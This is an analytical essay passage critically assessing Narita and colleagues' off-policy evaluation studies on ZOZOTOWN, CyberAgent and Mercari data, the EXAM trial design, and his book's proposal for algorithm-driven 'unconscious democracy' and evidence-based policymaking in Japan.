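Saito and colleagues conclude that estimators are less accurate in almost all situations when they have to predict the future. Their results support this only for predictions of Thompson sampling, where all 18 estimator settings they tried did worse on the later period. For predictions of random display, 11 of the 18 did better on the later period, mostly settings that relied heavily on the model and already had large errors. A week of data from one website is too little to establish how quickly predictions go out of date.

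The results for Switch-DR point to a practical difficulty. Its error in predicting random display in the later period ranged from 1.3% to 21.9% depending on the threshold, and the analyst found the best threshold by looking at the truth. A company using off-policy evaluation doesn't have the truth, so it can't choose the threshold this way. Saito and colleagues name this as an open problem. (These figures are from the 2020 text. A revised version appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.)

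### A harder test on advertising logs

Narita had already worked on similar problems with CyberAgent, whose algorithms choose the visual design of adverts. In *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020), Narita, Yasui and Yata tried to predict how a personalised rule would perform, using the log of a rule that ignored users' characteristics. CyberAgent had run both rules for seven days in four campaigns in a mobile game, with about 55 designs to choose from, so the true click rates were available.

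Their estimator adds a step called cross-fitting to the doubly robust method. A model tends to fit its training records too closely, which makes its errors look smaller than they are and weakens the correction. The analyst therefore splits the log in two, trains the model on one half and computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

Cross-fitting reduced the typical error to about 57% of the true click rate, compared with 73% for inverse probability weighting and 65% to 67% for other doubly robust versions. That is still a very large error. If the true click rate were 1%, a typical prediction might be 0.4% or 1.6%. Part of the error probably comes from noise in the "true" rates, because the study measured them over six-hour periods in which the personalised rule averaged only about 2,700 displays per campaign. Even so, this test is closer than ZOZOTOWN's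 to what companies want from off-policy evaluation, and its errors were about ten times as large as ZOZOTOWN's.

Narita, Yasui and Yata (2018), in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, proved that an analyst using inverse probability weighting should estimate the old rule's probabilities from the log even when the true ones are known. Suppose an even lottery happens to show A 520 times in 1,000 and A gets 21 clicks. Dividing by the expected 500 displays gives a click rate of 4.2%, while dividing by the actual 520 gives 4.0%. The estimated probability corrects for the 20 extra displays A got by chance. On 57,619 CyberAgent displays, using estimated probabilities narrowed the confidence intervals by 7% to 34%, depending on the estimation method.

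Using the narrower intervals, Narita and his coauthors predicted that choosing the best design for each user would raise clicks by 10% to 15%, and called the gain statistically significant. As at ZOZOTOWN, this was a prediction about a rule that had not been run. The evidence for significance is thin. With one way of estimating the probabilities, the old rule's click rate was 1.047 (in disguised units) and the new rule's interval began at 1.066. Comparing these two numbers ignores the uncertainty in the old rule's rate, whose interval reached 1.111.

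### Old rules that never randomise

Weighting can't evaluate a new option if the old rule never gave it a chance, which is the normal situation with a deterministic rule. In their 2020 discussion paper, 成田 and colleagues offer a formula that still works:

predicted value = average outcome under the old rule + treatment effect × change in the treatment rate

The method estimates the treatment effect from people near the old rule's boundary, using the approximate propensity score. In the tutoring example, suppose the city tutors 40% of pupils, the average spring score is 57 and tutoring adds 5 points. If a new rule selected 60% of pupils for tutoring, the predicted average would be 57 + 5 × 0.2, or 58.

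The formula assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so the prediction is 58 whether the extra places go to the weakest remaining pupils or to the strongest in the city. If weak pupils gain 8 points and strong pupils gain 1, the formula will be wrong about both plans and can't show which is better. Narita and colleagues say that an organisation can find a better algorithm by choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Under this formula, that means treating everyone if the effect is positive and no one if it is negative, unless treatment has a cost. Choosing between targeted rules requires estimates of how the effect varies from person to person.

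The ZOZOTOWN check does not test this formula. Narita and colleagues describe the estimators they used there as a slight extension of it, but they used inverse probability weighting and the doubly robust estimator. These methods are older than the formula, allow effects to vary and need a log from a rule that randomises, as both ZOZOTOWN rules did.

Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extended the formula to more than two options and applied it to the online marketplace Mercari. If options A and B share a boundary, and B and C share another, an analyst can estimate the difference between A and C by adding the differences between A and B and between B and C. In a simulation with a deterministic log, their method's typical error was 0.06, compared with 0.34 for the direct method. However, they had built the simulation so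 that effects really were constant, and had given the direct method a misspecified model.

Mercari offered a coupon worth 900 points ($8.34) to some customers who had signed up four days earlier and not yet bought anything. A model predicted how much the coupon would affect each customer, and the 80% with the largest predicted effects got it. In the raw data, customers selected for the coupon spent less than the others, and the gap was 17% of average spending. Near the cutoff, after controlling for the approximate propensity score, the coupon appeared to raise spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the radius used to compute the score.

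Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so a wider campaign pays for itself if each extra dollar of points used brings in more than $10 of purchases. The estimates ranged from $80 to $134, and Narita and colleagues concluded that expanding the campaign would be profitable. But the standard errors are large, and at three of the five radii the 95% interval includes the break-even value of $10. The estimates are also surprisingly high. At $92 per dollar, one fully used coupon would bring in about $770 of purchases within 18 days.

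The constant-effect assumption is also an odd fit here, because Mercari's rule is meant to find the customers on whom the coupon works best. In a 2022 Japanese account of the study, Narita and colleagues say the assumption will often fail. Without it, the estimate still applies to customers at the cutoff, so it could support lowering the cutoff slightly, but not sending coupons to everyone or replacing the model with a different one. Narita and colleagues suggest dividing customers into groups and assuming a constant effect within each, but every group would need members near the cutoff, and they leave open how to find suitable groups.

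### Larger catalogues and later work

The Open Bandit Dataset covers at most 80 items, a small version of the problem ZOZO faces, since ZOZOTOWN carried more than 7,400 brands at the end of 2019. The dataset records clicks, and a rule that gets more clicks may not sell more clothes or leave customers happier with their purchases. The analysis also assumes that clicks on an item don't depend on the two items beside it, which Saito and colleagues acknowledge may be false. They planned to add logs from personalised rules, which would allow a check on the kind of prediction companies most need.

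Large catalogues make the problem of rare choices much worse, because with 100,000 items nearly every choice is rare. Saito later worked on this problem with Thorsten Joachims. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution* (2023), which also addresses it, cites two of their papers. The first, from 2022, uses descriptions of the items, such as category or colour. A log may contain almost no displays of one particular blue shirt but thousands of blue shirts overall, so the analyst weights by how often each rule shows any blue shirt. The estimates are much more stable, but they are biased if something missing from the description also affects clicks. The second paper, from 2023, weights by groups of items and uses a model to predict the differences within each group.

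Narita's own 2025 papers address two other gaps, options that are new to the system and conditions that change over time. ZOZO's staff continue to combine live experiments with offline tests. In *Eコマース検索結果におけるクエリに応じたサムネイル最適化に関する実験的研究* (a study of matching thumbnail images to search queries), 伊澤, 吉本 and colleagues (2025) first showed shoppers on a live fashion site different pictures of the same product. The best picture depended on whether the search was for men's or women's clothes. They then used the data in offline tests of ways to choose pictures, and Thompson sampling with separate click rates for men's and women's searches performed best.

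## From evaluating algorithms to trusting them with public decisions

Narita was linking online shopping to government before he and his colleagues released the ZOZOTOWN data. His December 2019 RIETI talk, *Causal Machine Learning*, was subtitled "From 21st century web industry to 22nd century public policy".

He was more specific in the 2020 discussion paper on algorithms as natural experiments, where he and his colleagues name three kinds of public decision that fit their framework: school admissions, auctions and eligibility for public support. In an auction, the inputs *X* are the bids, the decision *Z* is who wins, and the outcome *Y* is how the bidder does afterwards. They also mention two Japanese schemes in the news during the pandemic, the employment adjustment subsidy and the business continuity grant. For these schemes, the inputs are an applicant's finances, the decision is whether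 the applicant qualifies, and the outcome is how they fare later.

The paper closes with "21st-century kaizen", named after the Japanese factory practice of constant small improvements. An organisation runs a rule, uses the resulting data to evaluate and improve it, then repeats the process with the improved rule. Narita and colleagues, whose working example was ZOZOTOWN, argue that this would produce good decisions without the cost of artificial trials or the risk of trying out a bad algorithm on people.

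In the 2022 article on Mercari's coupons, Narita and colleagues called the approach "data-driven institution design" and predicted that the loop would become normal in society. In a conference abstract on the same research, he wrote that the web industry now holds most of the value of data and algorithms, and that he wanted to return it to wider society. His RIETI talk *Public Policy in the 22nd Century* (2023) was on the same theme. His magazine series with Yata, "Designing society with data", had 22 instalments. The last, "Limits and prospects", appeared in *データとAIが変える社会のゆくえ* (2025), the August/September issue of the Japanese economics magazine 経済セミナー.

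Narita himself links evaluating rules to improving public ones. His claim that algorithms should also choose what governments aim for comes from his book, not from these papers.

### What the book adds

In *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, Narita (2022) calls for "remaking the rules of the game of politics", including elections. 杉谷 (Sugitani, 2023), a policy scholar at Iwate Prefectural University, summarises the argument in a review, *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』*. Narita uses data to show that democracies did badly in the pandemic and in economic growth, and he blames the internet and social media rather than foolish voters. He considers reforms such as electronic voting but doubts they would fix the underlying problem.

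His alternative is "unconscious democracy". Algorithms would analyse data on people's everyday behaviour to find out which issues matter most to them and which value judgments they favour. The government would then use evidence to choose measures that achieve those goals. Nobody would need to vote or deliberate. A politician's ability would no longer matter, so a mascot could do the job, which is why the book's subtitle mentions cats.

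Narita has reservations about evidence-based policymaking (EBPM), the practice of choosing public programmes by tested evidence of their effects. Sugitani reports that Narita published an essay in 2019, "Against evidence-based policy". In it, he argued that unstable political wishes still set the goals, so the evidence ends up serving whoever is in power. He wanted evidence to shape the goals as well.

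Together, the papers and the book suggest an argument with four premises. The list is a reconstruction, since Narita makes these points in different places.

1. Many public decisions already follow explicit rules.
2. The records of those decisions contain natural experiments.
3. Governments can therefore find better rules and adopt them step by step.
4. Governments can read the goals themselves from data on what people want.

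The research is relevant to the first three premises. It could also help with the second half of the book's proposal, choosing measures once the goals are fixed. But it doesn't address the fourth premise, because every method in the papers starts from an outcome *Y* that somebody has already picked, such as clicks, test scores or hospital patients.

### Rules that outsiders can't run

Many government decisions follow written rules, but outsiders cannot see some of those rules, such as the ones in the COMPAS program used in American courts. Many other decisions follow no rule. For example, a minister may choose which town gets a new bridge without writing down why.

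Narita and Yata's method can be used when a judge overrides a program's recommendation, but not when an official decides without one. A secret rule is an easier problem in principle, because a government could let researchers run it under supervision.

To estimate a grant's effect, researchers who know its exact formula also need the applications and records of what happened to the applicants. In *EBPM（エビデンスに基づく政策形成）入門*, an introduction to evidence-based policymaking, RIETI researcher 関沢 (Sekizawa, 2026) says that such data often exist but sit unused in Japanese government offices, where researchers can't access them.

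Some of the biggest public decisions also don't divide people into groups. Narita's public examples are all allocations, in which some people get a school place, a contract or a grant and others don't. A central bank's interest rate applies to the whole country, so nobody is just on the other side of a cutoff. The first premise is true of many decisions, but probably of a smaller share of what governments do than his lists suggest.

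### Moving a cutoff step by step

An effect measured at a cutoff may not hold for people far from it. The loop addresses this problem fairly well, because a government that moves its cutoff a little each time learns about a new group.

Suppose the city that tutors pupils who score below 50 considers a place worth its cost if it raises a pupil's score by at least 2 points. The city measures a gain of 5 points at the cutoff, so it raises the cutoff to 55. The next year it measures a gain of 3 points there and moves the cutoff to 60, where the gain is only 1 point, so it goes back to 55. The city can adjust its cutoff this way without assuming that tutoring helps every pupil equally, an assumption that Narita's formula for predicting the results of an untried rule requires.

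This works in theory, but it is slow because the city needs a year's test scores for each step. It also needs precise estimates. In the hospital study, the interval was too wide to show whether the money had raised or lowered patient numbers, so an official couldn't have used the estimate to decide which way to move the cutoff.

People also change their behaviour when a rule changes. In *政策にエビデンスが必要かどうかは国民が政策に何を求めるかによる*, slides for a 2023 RIETI symposium, 山口 (Yamaguchi) gives the example of hospitals that turn away patients with severe cancer to improve their cure rates. If a government started paying hospitals by cure rate, its old records would come from a time when hospitals had less reason to turn these patients away, so a prediction based on those records could be badly wrong.

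The next round of data in the loop would sometimes correct the mistake. In the cancer example, though, the patients whom hospitals turned away would be missing from the hospitals' records, so the new data would look like a success. The theory of repeated updating is also unfinished. In their 2022 article, Narita and colleagues say that their framework covers a single change of rule, and they leave open how an organisation should change its rule repeatedly.

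An explicit rule isn't necessarily a good one. Narita and Yata say they take a decision algorithm as given, "no matter whether it is good or bad". In their main public application, the relief money followed a published formula, and they found that the money had little effect on COVID-19 activity in hospitals. This is a reason to evaluate such formulas, but it doesn't support the idea that a formula allocates money better than officials would. They also didn't test a better formula that the government could have adopted instead.

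### Evidence-based policymaking in Japan

Even a well-supported finding has no effect unless a government acts on it. Sekizawa describes a mixed record in the United States, where policymakers ignored most evaluations. In the early 1970s, politicians pressed researchers for early results from trials of a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. By the time the final results arrived around 1980, people had lost interest. Trials of support for single mothers had more influence. They showed that time-limited support with encouragement to find work led to more employment and higher earnings than open-ended support, and these findings helped bring about a major welfare law in 1996.

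Japan has done much less testing, and Sekizawa reports that it has run hardly any randomised trials of public programmes. The government took up the term EBPM in about 2016, after a dispute among officials over the accuracy of GDP statistics, and made it part of existing review procedures. Sekizawa calls the result "Japanese-style EBPM". Many officials use EBPM to mean collecting and tidying up data. Others use it to mean drawing up logic models, which are diagrams of how a programme's budget and activities should lead to the intended result. A third group, mostly economists and some younger officials, uses it in its original sense of testing whether a programme caused an improvement.

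Some of Sekizawa's points strengthen Narita's case. Sekizawa cites a paper that proposes an "80% rule", under which about four in five public programmes have no effect. If that is roughly right, governments badly need a cheap way to tell which ones work. Sekizawa also points out that researchers can now often test programmes without running a trial, by applying methods such as regression discontinuity to existing government records. Narita has been making the same point since 2020.

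But the main obstacles in Japan are bureaucratic rather than statistical. Officials already spend so much time on reviews of doubtful value that people speak of "evaluation fatigue". In private, many admit they fear what a test would show about their own programmes. Sekizawa proposes an "EBPM 2.0" with rigorous tests of effects, better reasoning about programmes before they start, and wider access to administrative records. Narita's methods would fit well into the rigorous testing, and they depend on the wider access to records.

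In a later instalment, *第7話　信頼できるエビデンスの構築を目指して*, Sekizawa (June 2026) warns that agencies, beneficiaries and even researchers all have reasons to exaggerate a programme's effects. A think tank that an agency pays for an evaluation may tell the agency what it wants to hear. Narita and Yata's method would help a little, because an evaluator has less freedom to pick a flattering comparison group when the rule is public, though the evaluator still chooses the radius and the outcome.

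In *政府支出の効率化はなぜ進まないのか*, 中里 (Nakazato, 2024) complains that discussion of evidence-based policymaking (EBPM) tends to concentrate on refining methods, when it should ask why earlier attempts to make Japanese public spending more efficient, including accounting reform and formal policy evaluation, disappointed. Narita's technical work refines methods, and a better estimator doesn't give a ministry more reason to cut a programme that isn't working. The third premise is therefore weakest at the word "adopt". A ministry usually has to reopen a budget to act on its results, whereas ZOZO only had to change its website.

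### Trials that take participants' wishes into account

A trial can measure effects on people far from any cutoff, so Japan's shortage of trials is a loss. Narita has also worked on an ethical objection to trials. *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments* (Narita, 2021) gives the example of a trial in which a random draw decided which patients got the brain cancer therapy being tested. Within five years, 97% of the control group died, compared with 88% of the treated group.

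Narita proposes a design called Experiment-as-Market, or EXAM, which keeps the random draw but gives participants different chances. It works like this:

1. The experimenter predicts how much each participant would benefit from each treatment, and asks or estimates how much each would be willing to pay for it.
2. A computer gives every participant the same artificial budget to spend on chances of getting each treatment. No real money changes hands.
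3. The price of a treatment is *αe* + *β*, where *e* is the participant's predicted benefit and *α* is negative, so people who would benefit more pay less.
4. The computer "buys" the chances each participant would most want at those prices, and adjusts *α* and *β* until demand matches the number of places.
5. If anyone's chance is too close to 0 or 1, the computer blends everybody's chances with those of an ordinary trial, by just enough to fix the problem.
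6. The experimenter draws the assignments at random, using the final chances.

Suppose 200 households each want one of 100 places and have 30 tokens to spend. A guaranteed place costs 45 tokens for the 100 households with large predicted benefits and 90 for the rest. Each household in the first group can buy a two-thirds chance of a place, and each in the second group a one-third chance, which fills 100 places on average. An ordinary trial would give every household a 50% chance.

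The experimenter knows everyone's chances, so comparing treated and untreated people with equal chances gives unbiased estimates, just as in a school lottery. Everyone has some chance of every treatment, so the experimenter can estimate the average effect on all participants, not only those near a boundary. Narita also proves that no other design within the same limits can make some participants better off in expectation, by either measure of welfare, without making others worse off. In a large enough trial, participants gain almost nothing by lying about what they want.

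Narita tested EXAM by simulating a new trial with data from a Kenyan trial in which researchers had randomly chosen which of 200 springs to protect from contamination. The researchers followed about 1,500 households and found that protection cut child diarrhoea by about a quarter. Compared with an ordinary trial, the simulated EXAM trial gave more treatment to households that valued clean water and whose children would benefit from it, and it produced similar estimates of the effect. Participants almost always did best by reporting their true preferences.

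In *Incorporating participant welfare and ethics into RCTs*, published on Development Impact, the World Bank economist Berk Özler welcomes the idea but raises two doubts. The first is that EXAM's benefits depend on good predictions, and predictions for individual households are noisy. The second is that the simulation assigned protection to households, while the original trial assigned it to springs. This second doubt looks like a serious problem for the Kenyan case, because protecting a spring protects everyone who draws water from it, so neighbours who share one can't have different chances of protection.

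The design also isn't neutral about fairness, because the experimenter chooses to give better odds to those who would benefit more. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves some participants preferring others' chances. Narita writes that equal budgets prevent this, which is true among people with the same predicted benefit. In the example above, though, any household with a one-third chance would rather have a two-thirds chance.

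### Who chooses the goal

EXAM is the closest of these technical papers to the book's idea of using people's preferences, but it does much less. Participants express a preference only about their own treatment. If several outcomes matter, Narita says, the experimenter can predict the effect on "a known function of these outcomes". Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how to weigh the outcomes, for example how many days of illness are worth a day of school.

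Counting clicks can be enough for a shop, but public aims conflict, and officials often avoid saying how they would trade them off. 仲田 (Nakata, 2023), who supplied simulations to the Japanese government during the pandemic, describes this in *パンデミック政策におけるEBPM*. Officials often wanted to know how restrictions would affect infections, hospital beds and deaths. They hardly ever asked about the effects on society and the economy, and they never asked how the best policy would change if the government ranked its aims differently. They also didn't particularly ask for studies of what past measures had achieved.

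Narita would use data on the public's wishes to decide the ranking. He has a point about elections, which give a voter one choice every few years between large bundles of policies. Data on what people do could show a lot that a ballot doesn't.

Sugitani's review gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. One is that preferences change quickly. The philosopher Hiroki Azuma once proposed something similar, but later worried that if a system measured the public will in real time, today's opinion would differ from tomorrow's. Sugitani suggests that the slowness of elections may be partly a benefit. An algorithm might average several years of data and be steadier than a vote on a single day, and Sugitani accepts that careful design might avoid the problem. But somebody would have to choose how many years to average, and that choice could change the result.

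Sugitani also argues that evidence can't settle some questions, such as whether Japan should revise Article 9 of its constitution, which renounces war. People's views depend on how they read the international situation, what kind of country they want and how they understand the last war. Polls are often close to evenly split. An algorithm could measure that split very precisely, but the result would not be a good reason to choose either side.

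The review's broadest objection is that Narita criticises elections but doesn't address democracy's deeper weakness, which is that a system that carries out whatever people want has no standard for judging whether they want something good. Elected governments have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. The stronger reason for preferring elections is that they come with campaigns and debates in which people try to change each other's minds. A system that uses only data on people's behaviour would leave out this persuasion.

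People may also change their behaviour to influence the data once they know that it sets policy. Narita's proof that honesty benefits participants in EXAM doesn't apply here, because it covers participants who each get their own chance of a treatment, whereas a tax law or a constitution is the same for everyone. A well-organised group could flood the data with signs of what it wants.

Whoever runs such a system must decide which data count as evidence of what people want, and how much weight to give someone who leaves little data online. Voters can remove a minister who gets these decisions wrong. If politicians are only mascots, the people who build and maintain the algorithm make the decisions instead, and the public would need another way to remove those people.
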